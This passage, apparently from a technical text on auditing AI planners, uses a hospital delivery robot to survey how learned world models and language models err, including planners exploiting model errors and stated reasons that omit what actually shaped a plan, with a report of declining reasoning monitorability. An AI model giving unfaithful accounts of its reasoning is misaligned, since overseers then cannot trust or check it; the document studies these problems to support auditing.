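They also used the model from one checkpoint to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own checkpoint. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits what planning can achieve, because a deeper search of a model will not find a better policy if the model's estimates don't show that it is better.

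The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn similar rewards within five steps. A test like this could easily mislead an auditor. For example, a hospital robot ten steps from its next delivery will earn nothing in the next five, whatever it does, so a model that always predicted zero reward would get a perfect score.

### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues then asked how much these errors affect planning. MuZero's search is normally guided by a policy prior, the action probabilities from its prediction function. For a "free search", they gave every action the same prior probability. In both the normal and free searches, they also replaced the network's value estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that the value network could not make up for a poor dynamics model.

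| Environment | Free search with the learned model | Search guided by the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, but much worse than with the true model | Better than the prior alone, but the gain is limited |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone, but the gain is limited |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

Besides saving time, the policy prior makes the search more reliable. The network learns it from the agent's own behaviour, so it favours actions that are common in the training data, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, imagined trajectories had smaller errors when the prior guided the search. An auditor who tests the model with random actions may therefore find large errors that the planner seldom encounters. Some of these errors start to matter when, say, a closed lift forces the robot to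 do something new, and an auditor who tests only the agent's usual actions will miss them.

How much search matters depends on the task. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the control of simulated bodies. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, agents that searched during training but acted directly on the policy prior when tested had a median score of 90. Searching at test time was crucial in only a few tasks, such as Go.

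Searching longer or with the true simulator made little difference either. Giving trained agents 625 simulations per decision, several times the usual number, lowered the median score by about 5 points. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised it by only about 2. In many of these tasks, then, correcting a false prediction in a trained agent might barely change its behaviour. But the model also helped shape the policy during training, so an early error could still affect the policy after someone had corrected the model.

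Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which examines every available action before looking further ahead. Performance dropped sharply, even with the true simulator. They attribute this to the value function, which was probably less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. A planner can therefore choose bad actions even if its dynamics model passes every test.

### Pictures of predicted states

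Comparing rewards tests only the model's reward predictions, but decoded pictures can show some of its other predictions. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with a decoder on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (where players try to get five stones in a row) and three Atari games. They first checked whether the decoder had changed how well MuZero played.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
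| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Elo rating |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Elo rating |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Average score |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Average score |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Average score |

An 89-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 62 per cent of games. But varying only the weights of the extra training terms produced Go ratings from 919 to 1,131, so the differences in the table are weak evidence that the decoder helps or harms.

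They then decoded states that the model had predicted 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead, and compared the pictures with the real ones.

| Game | Decoded from the current observation | Decoded from predicted states |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Stones accurate | Clear for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
| Gomoku | Some blurred stones in the wrong places | Clear for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Paddle, bricks and score can also blur |
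| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Pacman, ghosts and score can blur |
| Pong | Ball blurred | Ball and score can blur |

The model was trained on rollouts of five steps. In the Atari games, its mistakes increased with the number of steps, especially for small moving objects. When the model was rolled forward from the start of a game, the decoded images drifted away from the real ones. In the board games, the decoded images followed the real course of play fairly well despite individual mistakes.

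The ball missing from the decoded Breakout frames is weak evidence of a gap in the hidden state, since the agent probably would not have averaged 359 points without information about where the ball was. An object's appearance in a decoded frame can also be misleading, because a decoder may output what is usually there even if the hidden state doesn't encode it.

If nearly every image from the hospital shows a tube on the robot's tray, the decoder could learn to draw a tube in every picture. The auditor should decode pairs of states that differ only in whether the tray holds a tube, and check that the pictures differ in the same way. If they do, the state contains the information, but the planner might not use it.

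### Impossible positions and averaged errors

Guei and colleagues also decoded a search tree from Gomoku and found positions that the rules forbid. Some moves placed a stone on an occupied point, and others came after the game was over. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, but the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. As with the impossible diagonal moves in the four-room grid, these false predictions did little harm to planning.

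From results like these, Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects the model's errors. The search judges each action by the average of many predicted values, which can be accurate if some are too high and others too low. They write this average as *μ* + *Δ*, where *μ* is the true value and *Δ* is the mean error. A standard result about tree search implies that the search will settle on the best action if *Δ* shrinks to zero.

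Based on their experiments, the researchers assume that *Δ* shrinks. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive predictions were much more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, apparently because the errors were consistently in the same direction. The test also counted no error when the network misjudged the real and predicted positions in the same way, because the researchers treated the network's values for the real positions as correct.

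Playing strength is a more direct check. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Planning therefore does not always correct a model's errors, because a search can average out errors that point in different directions but cannot remove a bias they share.

### How planners exploit errors

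A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick one its model overrates, even if the model's errors would mostly cancel out when averaged over all plans. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be too high by about 0.25 on average. With 10,000 plans, the figure rises to about 0.39, so a longer search can raise the chosen plan's estimate without making the plan any better.

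Researchers call the resulting failures model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition. Let *J*(*π*) be the value of policy *π* in the real environment and *Ĵ*(*π*) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

*J*(*π*) > *J*(*π′*) and *Ĵ*(*π′*) > *Ĵ*(*π*).

The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a model must reverse the order of at least one pair of policies unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does or gives them all the same value. This holds for any set of policies that includes all small variations of some policy, and restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not prevent reversals.

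The theorem doesn't say that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it. A second result limits its size. Let *δ* be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. No pair of policies can then be reversed by more than *ε* in both the model and the environment, provided that the effective horizon 1/(1 − *γ*) is at most

*H* = [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)] / 2.

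For *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.01, this gives 11 steps. A model ten times more accurate gives about 33. He et al. trained their Cart Pole agents with *γ* = 0.997, an effective horizon of 333 steps, which would require a *δ* of about 0.000009. An auditor also cannot establish *δ* by sampling, because it is the worst error over every state and action.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often exploitation happens. One of their tests used DINO-WM, a model that predicts features of future images, on the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new ones similar to those, and repeated. The researchers ran the current plan in the simulator after every round.

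| Rounds of planning | Problems that the plan solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. The planner solved 122 problems at some point in its 30 rounds, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, or 52 per cent. The researchers tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner this way. In seven, the final plans failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems solved at some point, and in the other six they failed on at most 8 per cent.

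Ordinary evaluations can hide this. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds and lets the agent plan again, and with two plans the agent solved 88 per cent of the problems. The model's predicted cost was also barely better than guessing at telling failed plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The cause on Wall was a mistake in the training data. The stored positions recorded only half of the movement visible in the images, so the model underestimated how far an action would move the agent. Its error on held-out data looked normal. Correcting the positions raised the success rate from 39 to 82 per cent. In a written model, the same mistake might have been one wrong number in one effect, which a reader could have spotted.

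Tian, Wen and Li also propose a repair that does not require finding the cause. They train a small network to infer actions from pairs of successive states, then penalise plans whose actions do not match the states that the model predicts. This raised success on Wall to 76 per cent, but brought no significant gain for the planners that rarely lost problems. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead runs the planner's proposed action sequences in a simulator, then retrains the model on those sequences and their true outcomes. An auditor can also test the model on sequences the planner proposes, since the model's errors matter most there.

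### Checking that predictions respond to actions

A model can predict recorded data well while making little use of the action it receives. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) explains that some training objectives allow this because the recorded future already reflects what the agent did. If the hospital's robot took the lift in nearly every recording, a model that always predicted its arrival at the laboratory would seldom be wrong, but it would be useless for deciding whether to take the lift.

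The test is to change an action and see whether the prediction changes as the environment does. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, use a measure called Action Perturbation, or AP. If *Δ* is the change in the real outcome and *Δ̂* is the change in the predicted one, then

AP = ‖*Δ̂* − *Δ*‖ / ‖*Δ*‖.

An AP of 0 means the model predicted the change exactly. A model that ignores the action scores 1, and any score above 1 is worse than ignoring it. AP differs from ordinary prediction error. A model that always places the robot one metre too far left is wrong about every position, but its AP is 0 because the error cancels in the subtraction.

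The researchers retrained the dynamics part of an existing robot model on three kinds of data, then tested it on pushing a cube and inserting a peg. They altered one action slightly and compared the outcomes five steps later.

| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Demonstrations with random changes to the actions | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
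| Even coverage of the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

Part of each AP score comes from the method for reading positions out of the hidden state, which would produce scores of 0.37 on Push and 0.19 on Peg even if the predictions were perfect. The comparison still shows how much the training data matter. On Peg, the model that had seen only expert behaviour did worse than one that ignored the change, and after ten steps all three versions did worse than it. Gaggar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how closely AP relates to successful planning.

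Models that generate video have similar problems. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six such models 1,750 action sequences and replayed each one in a robot simulator. Some sequences came from expert demonstrations. Others were expert actions with small changes, expert actions moved to a different starting state, actions from a trained policy, or samples from the robot's feasible actions. When trained only on expert demonstrations, all six models were less accurate on the other kinds of sequence.

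Some failures were easy to see, such as an arm that broke apart or disappeared. In others, the video looked convincing but the arm did not make the commanded movement, which a human reviewer could easily miss. Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest movement error of the six models, but about 13 per cent of its videos failed the visual quality check.

*Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) varied the steering input of a driving model and measured how far the predicted scene moved sideways. The shift was large enough to detect in only 18 of the 40 test scenes, and it was in the right direction in all 18. A shift in the right direction is little evidence that the car turned by the right amount.

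A model is sometimes right to predict that an action will change nothing, such as pressing the lift button again when the lift is already on its way. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) therefore recommends checking that an action has a visible effect in the environment before counting a missed effect as a model error. In that paper's test environment, many actions had little effect, and much of that effect did not show up in the observations.

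Better performance after training on a model's predictions doesn't show that the model predicts the results of actions correctly, either. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that generated videos could improve a robot's policy just by adding visual variety, even if the actions in them have the wrong results. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, also treats responding correctly to actions and being useful for a task as separate properties that need separate evidence.

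### Truth, use, content and omission

These tests mainly show whether the model is accurate for the predictions, states and actions that the auditor tried. They show less about what the model assumes, because even a thousand correct predictions about lift rides do not give the auditor a rule that covers the next ride.

Testing whether a planner uses its model's predictions requires changing the planner. Hamrick and colleagues switched off the search and replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which showed how much the agents depended on the learned model as a whole. To find out whether the hospital's planner relies on one prediction, such as the time a lift takes, an auditor would have to alter that prediction and see whether the plan changes.

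Omissions are the hardest errors to find, because the comparison covers only what the environment records and the auditor measures. A computer game's program is the real environment, but a robot simulator is a written domain model with its own omissions. If the hospital tests its network against a simulator that doesn't model temperature, the network and the simulator can agree on every delivery even if the real samples spoil.

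## Asking a language model what it assumes

An auditor can question a language model in ordinary words, which neither a PDDL file nor a MuZero-style network allows. Suppose the hospital replaces the robot's planner with a language model that receives a request such as "take this blood sample to the laboratory" and returns a list of actions. Its assumptions about lifts and blood are then implicit world knowledge. The model's answers about them may be false, and even a true answer may state something the model did not use to make the plan.

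### Five ways to ask

In the invented example below, it is nine in the evening. The robot is on the ward with sample `s1` on its tray, which can hold only one sample, and sample `s2` still needs to be transported.

| What the auditor asks | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| What must hold before the robot can pick up a sample, and what does picking it up change? | The robot must be beside the sample with an empty tray. Afterwards the sample is on the tray. |
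| The robot takes the lift to the laboratory. What is the situation now? | The robot and `s1` are in the laboratory. `s2` is still on the ward. |
| Before the ride, can the robot pick up `s2`? | Yes, they are both on the ward. |
| Before you plan, what are you assuming? | The lift runs at all hours, the laboratory is open, and the sample can travel at room temperature. |
| Suppose the plan fails. What went wrong? | The lift was out of service, nobody was there to receive the sample, or the sample got too warm. |

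The first answer gives a general rule, and the third breaks it, because the tray is already full. This could not happen in a PDDL file, where every case follows from the same few lines. A language model generates each answer separately, so the auditor should ask for both the rule and some specific cases, and check them for contradictions.

The fourth answer contains a false assumption, because the lift needs a staff card after eight, but someone can correct it. The answer also conflicts with the fifth, which names warmth as a possible cause of failure. None of the checks on the PDDL file could find the missing cold-storage rule, but a language model's answer to an open question may mention it. But the fifth question presupposes a failure, so the model will list causes whether or not they are likely, and the laboratory staff have to judge which ones matter.

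An auditor who asks whether the sample has to stay cold has already told the model that temperature might be important. It is safer to ask open questions first, record the answers, and then ask about particular risks.

Deciding when to ask for the assumptions is harder. If the model lists them before it plans, the list becomes part of the text it generates the plan from, and may change the plan. If the hospital doesn't request such a list in daily use, the audit then tests a slightly different planner from the one the hospital uses. A list written after the plan can't have influenced it, but the model may just produce reasons that fit the plan.

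### Yes-or-no questions and open questions

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models answer the first three kinds of question correctly. It generated the questions from 13 PDDL domains, so that planning software could establish the right answers. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an action was possible in the state described, and others offered four options. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right option 78 per cent of the time, and its early reasoning model o1-preview did so 87 per cent of the time.

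A planner, however, has to find the possible actions itself rather than choose from four options. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore contains 1,040 open questions, which ask for every action that is possible now, or for every fact that an action makes true or false. GPT-4o listed the possible actions correctly in 25 per cent of cases and the effects in 78 per cent. o1-preview managed 44 and 89 per cent.

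The prompts described each domain in a few sentences and did not list every precondition, so missing rules could have caused some of the errors. But another model, DeepSeek V3, still made errors when the researchers added the PDDL files, which contain the rules, to its prompt. Its score on possible actions rose only from 21 to 32 per cent.

Those models date from 2024. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested newer open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The accuracy of the answers still depended heavily on the form of the question:

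| Subject of the question | Yes or no | Four options | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a plan works, or where it first fails | 71% | 49% | 46% |
| What an action changes | 85% | 83% | 46% |
| Facts that can never become true | 75% | 72% | 29% |
| Facts that every successful plan must make true | 77% | 77% | 25% |
| Actions that are possible now | 82% | 79% | 16% |
| Actions that can never become possible | 63% | 66% | 3% |

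Guessing would score 50 per cent on the yes-or-no questions and about 25 per cent on those with four options. Strict marking also explains part of the gap, because a list of possible actions scores zero if one action is missing or wrong. If a model judged each of eight actions correctly 82 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right only about 20 per cent of the time. An auditor has the same problem, because a list of the robot's preconditions that omits the staff card is missing a precondition that matters.

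An auditor who already has a list of candidate assumptions will therefore get more accurate answers by asking yes-or-no questions about them. If the model has to supply the list, the list will probably have gaps.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether one general planning ability could explain the results. They borrowed a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, after a penalty for complexity, each model had two abilities, and the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly was

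*p*ᵢⱼ = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ₁ − *b*ⱼ₁) × *σ*(*θ*ᵢ₂ − *b*ⱼ₂),

where *σ* converts any number into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90 per cent chance on the first part of a question and 20 per cent on the second would answer correctly 18 per cent of the time.

The researchers interpret the first ability as working out single steps, such as what an action changes, and the second as surveying everything that could happen, such as which facts can never become true. The first improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but the second hardly improved. On this evidence, an auditor can trust a language model's answer about one lift ride more than its claim that no sequence of rides could strand the robot. If a PDDL file exists, a model checker will answer the second kind of question far more reliably.

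When it reasoned step by step, the largest Qwen3.5 model tested (27 billion parameters) listed the possible actions correctly in 39 per cent of cases and effects in 76 per cent, somewhat below o1-preview. It found the first faulty step of a plan in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for o1-preview, whose wrong answers were usually off by one step. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary models, which may do considerably better, judging by results on whole plans.

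### Good plans reveal little about assumptions

PlanBench, an earlier suite of eight kinds of planning question, includes producing a whole plan. Its problems come from a small number of domains, mostly variants of Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, gave newer models four sets of its problems without any planning software to help:

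| Problem set | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 97% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 33% | 97% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7% | 98% |

This table is not a reliable ranking of the two models. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5.4, averaged 77 per cent on the same sets, so the scores probably depend on more than ability, perhaps on how long each model reasons before it answers. Another language model marked the plans by comparing them with a reference solution, a method that La Malfa and colleagues warn can be unreliable.

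Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, avoided that problem by checking every plan with VAL. They also used harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld compared with at most five in PlanBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly generated tasks, and the best classical planner they ran solved 234 within its time and memory limits. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

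Language models can now plan in tasks like these, contrary to the old claim that they can't. But the researchers gave each model the complete PDDL files, so it did not have to supply any assumptions about what actions require. A model could solve all of these tasks and still assume, in the hospital, that blood can be transported safely at room temperature.

### Language models as simulators

To answer the second question in the hospital example, the language model must predict the next state, so it acts as a simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems of this kind, which it calls text world models. They take a state and an action and return a written account of what follows, such as the output of a command or the next page of a website. An auditor can read the prediction directly, without the decoder that a MuZero-style state needs.

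The survey reports that single predictions are about 99 per cent accurate for language models trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions in well-structured text environments, including ALFWorld, a simulated household. Some systems predict only what changes, which saves a lot of text when one click alters a small part of a long web page. In one comparison, this worked about as well over a few steps as predicting the page's code, but it deteriorated fastest over longer sequences.

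Direct effects are also easier to predict than indirect ones. When the robot rides the lift, the sample on its tray moves too, as an indirect effect. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa et al., 2025) includes questions that depend on indirect effects. GPT-4o solved none of them, and o1-preview scored 18.4 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should still ask about the sample, the tray and the lift after each step, as well as the robot.

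Developers can also train a model on this kind of knowledge. Li and colleagues describe work by Xie and colleagues (2025) that splits the prediction into two parts. One predicts what must hold before an action can happen, and the other predicts how the situation changes afterwards. Both parts work on short, ordinary-language descriptions of everyday activities. The split matches the structure of a PDDL action and helps with diagnosis, because an auditor can see whether a model is wrong about when the lift is available or about what a ride does.

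*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a much larger effort. The Qwen Team trained language models on more than ten million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, including a computer terminal, a web browser and an Android phone. The prompt describes the starting state and can add special conditions. One example prompt specifies that the computer has only 2 GB of free disk space and that a large software package should download normally and then fail to install.

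The hospital could use a simulator in the same way, by specifying that the lift stalls for two hours and asking what state the sample is in. If the answer doesn't mention that the sample has warmed, the auditor has found an assumption to investigate. The auditor should leave the warming out of the prompt, because otherwise the simulator would just repeat it.

But if the planner doesn't consult the simulator, the answer shows only what the model predicts when asked, which may differ from what influenced the plan.

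### Requirements that users leave unsaid

A person who asks for a blood sample to go to the laboratory expects it to arrive usable, but seldom says so. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents meet such unstated requirements. They wrote 205 scenarios around tasks on an iPhone, in which an agent could inspect and change settings, files and apps. Each request sounded simple, but a correct solution also had to meet a requirement the user had left out. The agent could discover this requirement by exploring the environment, but could not ask the user.

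| Type of requirement | Scenarios | Example of a request | What the user leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts should still get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files without backups |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new vendor | Remove internal comments about prices |
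| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calls for someone with impaired vision | Use larger text and voice guidance |

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulated the phone from a written description that included rules hidden from the agent. Another model checked the agent's actions and the final settings against a list of conditions, and the agent passed only if it met every one. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios, with a margin of error of about seven points. On average it met 73 per cent of the conditions in a scenario, so many of its failures were partial.

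These rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one passed it completely. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5 passed 45 per cent and its successor GPT-5.1 only 21 per cent, so a newer model is not necessarily better at this. Longer reasoning added at most about 1.5 points. Newer models have since been released and may score differently.

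Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Often the agent acted on what it saw at the start and never looked further. In other cases, it turned on a feature but missed a setting the feature depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. In the hospital, a label on the tube might give the storage temperature, but that helps only if the planner has the robot read it.

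The benchmark measures what agents do when nobody asks about their assumptions. An agent that ignores a requirement might well have named it if asked what could go wrong. If so, the hospital would have a reason to ask its planner the fifth question before every delivery, and then to check that the plan deals with the answers.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

The main objection to questioning a language model is that the assumption it states may not be the one that shaped the plan. Suppose the hospital's model puts the sample in a cool box and, when the auditor asks why, answers that blood spoils when warm. The answer is true, but the model may have included the box only because cool boxes often appear in texts about blood samples. In that case, it might also chill a sample that has to stay warm. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the output, so a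 true reason can still be unfaithful.

Models that reason in writing before they answer seem to avoid this problem, since the reasoning comes first and can affect the plan. But the reasoning may still leave something out. In one of the phone scenarios, for example, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The agent has to switch to mono sound, and a hidden rule makes the switch pause the podcast.

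The agent in the published record switched to mono, centred the balance and then pressed play, giving a reason at each step. For the last step, it wrote that everything was set up and it would now start the podcast, but it did not mention the pause that made this step necessary. An auditor can't tell from the stated reason whether the agent noticed the pause or pressed play as a routine last step. The difference would matter if the next task required the podcast to stay off.

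Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion if they treat written reasoning as complete. Corrêa and colleagues ran their tasks a second time with every name replaced by a random string. In four of the eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised the puzzle anyway, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped it. In the other four, its reasoning never named the puzzle, and it did almost as well as it had with the original names. The researchers infer that the model's ability goes beyond recall. That is plausible, but it assumes that the model would have written down any puzzle it recognised.

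Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model's answers can differ from the information inside it. They showed Qwen3.5 models candidate answers to planning questions and asked whether each was valid. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that makes the same judgement from the numbers inside the network. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time on average, and the models' own answers 50 per cent:

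| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

In about a third of cases, the network contained information that pointed to the right judgement, but the model stated the wrong one. This was most common with questions about what an action changes, where it happened in 45 per cent of cases. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the relevant information. However, the averages include very small models, and the probe, unlike the models, was trained for this task. The result also doesn't show which information the models would use to make a plan.

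An auditor can test faithfulness directly by changing something that should affect the plan and checking whether the stated reasons change with it. For example, the auditor could add a note that the head nurse prefers the east lift. If the plan switches to the east lift and the stated reason is that this lift is faster, the explanation has left out what changed the plan. Written reasoning may also become less informative over time. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well an observer can detect problems by reading a model's reasoning, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

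### Checking the stated assumptions anyway

An auditor can use a stated assumption without knowing whether it caused the plan. Suppose the model lists three assumptions before it plans: the lift runs at all hours, the laboratory accepts samples until ten, and the sample can be out of the refrigerator for thirty minutes. Hospital staff can check all three, and they will correct the first and may confirm the other two. If the plan then has the robot wait forty-five minutes for a porter, it conflicts with the third assumption, and the hospital can reject it without knowing how the network produced it.

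The list is a specification that the plan has to meet. It doesn't have to be an accurate account of how the model found the plan, because the auditor doesn't need to follow the search, just as with a plan that VAL has checked.

If the hospital still has its PDDL file, software can check some of the claims. *ACPBench Hard* includes programs that do this for its open questions. To check a claim that the robot can never return to the ward, a program sets the return as the goal and runs a planner. If the planner finds a plan, the claim is false.

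A claim that something must happen in every successful delivery, such as the robot carrying the sample, takes an extra step:

1. Add a fact, `never-carried`, that is true at the start.
2. Change `pick-up` so that it makes this fact false.
3. Add `never-carried` to the goal and run a planner.

If no plan exists, every successful delivery involves carrying the sample. Kokel and colleagues use such checks because an open question can have too many right answers to store in advance. Like VAL, though, these checks compare a claim only with the file, not with the hospital.

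The file doesn't cover temperature or opening hours, so someone has to check claims about them with the staff. This takes time, and the hospital would have to repeat at least part of the work for every plan, because a language model may rely on different assumptions when the request changes. Unlike a repair to a PDDL file, a correction to a language model's answer affects later plans only if their prompts include it and the model uses it.

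Checking the list also can't reveal an assumption that the model never stated and nobody else thought of, or predict what the planner will do next time. If tonight's plan includes a cool box and the stated reason is that blood spoils, the hospital can approve tonight's delivery. But to find out whether the model will pack a cool box for tomorrow's sample, or leave it out for a sample that has to stay warm, the auditor has to change the request and see what the model plans.

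## Testing a language model's assumptions by changing the task

An auditor can test whether a language model takes a sample's temperature into account by giving it two requests that differ only in the temperature the sample needs, then comparing the plans. Changing a fact that matters to the task should change the plan in a way the auditor can predict, while changing an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the lift doors, should leave the plan the same. Both comparisons provide evidence about what the plan depends on, whatever reasons the model gives for it.

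### Paired requests for the delivery robot

Suppose the hospital has a main lift and a slower east lift, and the ward keeps cool boxes for samples that need them. Two facts with two values each give four versions of the same delivery:

| | Label says "keep at room temperature" | Label says "keep at 2–8 °C" |
|---|---|---|
| Main lift in service | Main lift, no cool box | Main lift, cool box |
| Main lift out of service | East lift, no cool box | East lift, cool box |

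The requests in each row differ only in the label, and those in each column differ only in whether the main lift is in service. Running all four also shows whether the effect of one fact depends on the other. For example, the model might pack a cool box only when the main lift is out of service, because the request then suggests a delay.

The test has six steps:

1. Choose a fact, and write down how each plan should differ before running anything.
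2. Draw deliveries at random from the robot's real work, and write each request in two versions that differ only in that fact.
3. Run each version in a new session, with the prompt and settings that the hospital uses every day.
4. Mark what each plan does, such as which lift it uses, and ignore its wording.
5. Count a pair as passed only if both plans are right.
6. Add control pairs that differ in something irrelevant, to see how often the plan changes for no good reason.

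The fifth step matters because a model that always packs a cool box would be right about every cold sample, and so get half of the single requests right, but would fail every pair. The controls matter because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two identical requests can produce different plans.

If the model fails a share *p* of pairs, the chance that it passes *n* independent pairs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 0.05, so

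*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The number of pairs rises if some of them fail:

| Failure rate to rule out | Pairs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The auditor has to fix the number of pairs in advance, because adding more after each failure until the total looks good enough would weaken the guarantee. These figures apply to one fact, so testing the lift and the label separately takes twice as many pairs. Running one delivery 59 times gives evidence only about that delivery.

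If both lifts were out of service, the correct answer would be that no plan exists. Language models have done badly at this. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked the answers against hidden PDDL files. Ten tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. One of the four was the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer models may do better.

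An unchanged plan is therefore ambiguous when no correct plan exists, because the model may have ignored the broken lift or may tend to produce a plan whatever the circumstances. Including the east lift avoids this problem because every version of the request then has a correct plan.

### A precondition that the request leaves out

Changing a single fact can also test whether a model accounts for an unstated precondition. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven language models whether someone who wanted their car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Six of the models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Across three scenarios with a hidden requirement, those six answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly.

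The researchers compared the car wash with a coffee shop and varied the distance to both. Distance is a good reason to drive to a coffee shop, but it should not affect whether someone drives to a car wash. In all seven models, however, the preference for walking changed with distance in much the same way for both, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97 on the car wash. The need for the car shifted the answers towards driving by a roughly constant amount, so it worked more like one consideration among several than a precondition.

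The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving in all six wordings, but distance also affected its preference. An auditor should therefore try several values of a fact before concluding that the planner treats it as a requirement. For the hospital, the auditor could test the cold sample on a two-minute trip as well as a two-hour one.

The rest of the prompt can also change the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the same question and instructions to reason in a set structure. With only those instructions in its prompt, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials of a repeat test. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt like those in commercial products, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another.

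In the version with 6 correct answers, 7 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those recommended driving. The other 5 stated the precondition without following it, and 4 responses correctly recommended driving without stating it. The scoring matched phrases, which can misclassify an answer, but these results are a reason to score the plan separately from the explanation. The hospital would also have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the planner's prompt.

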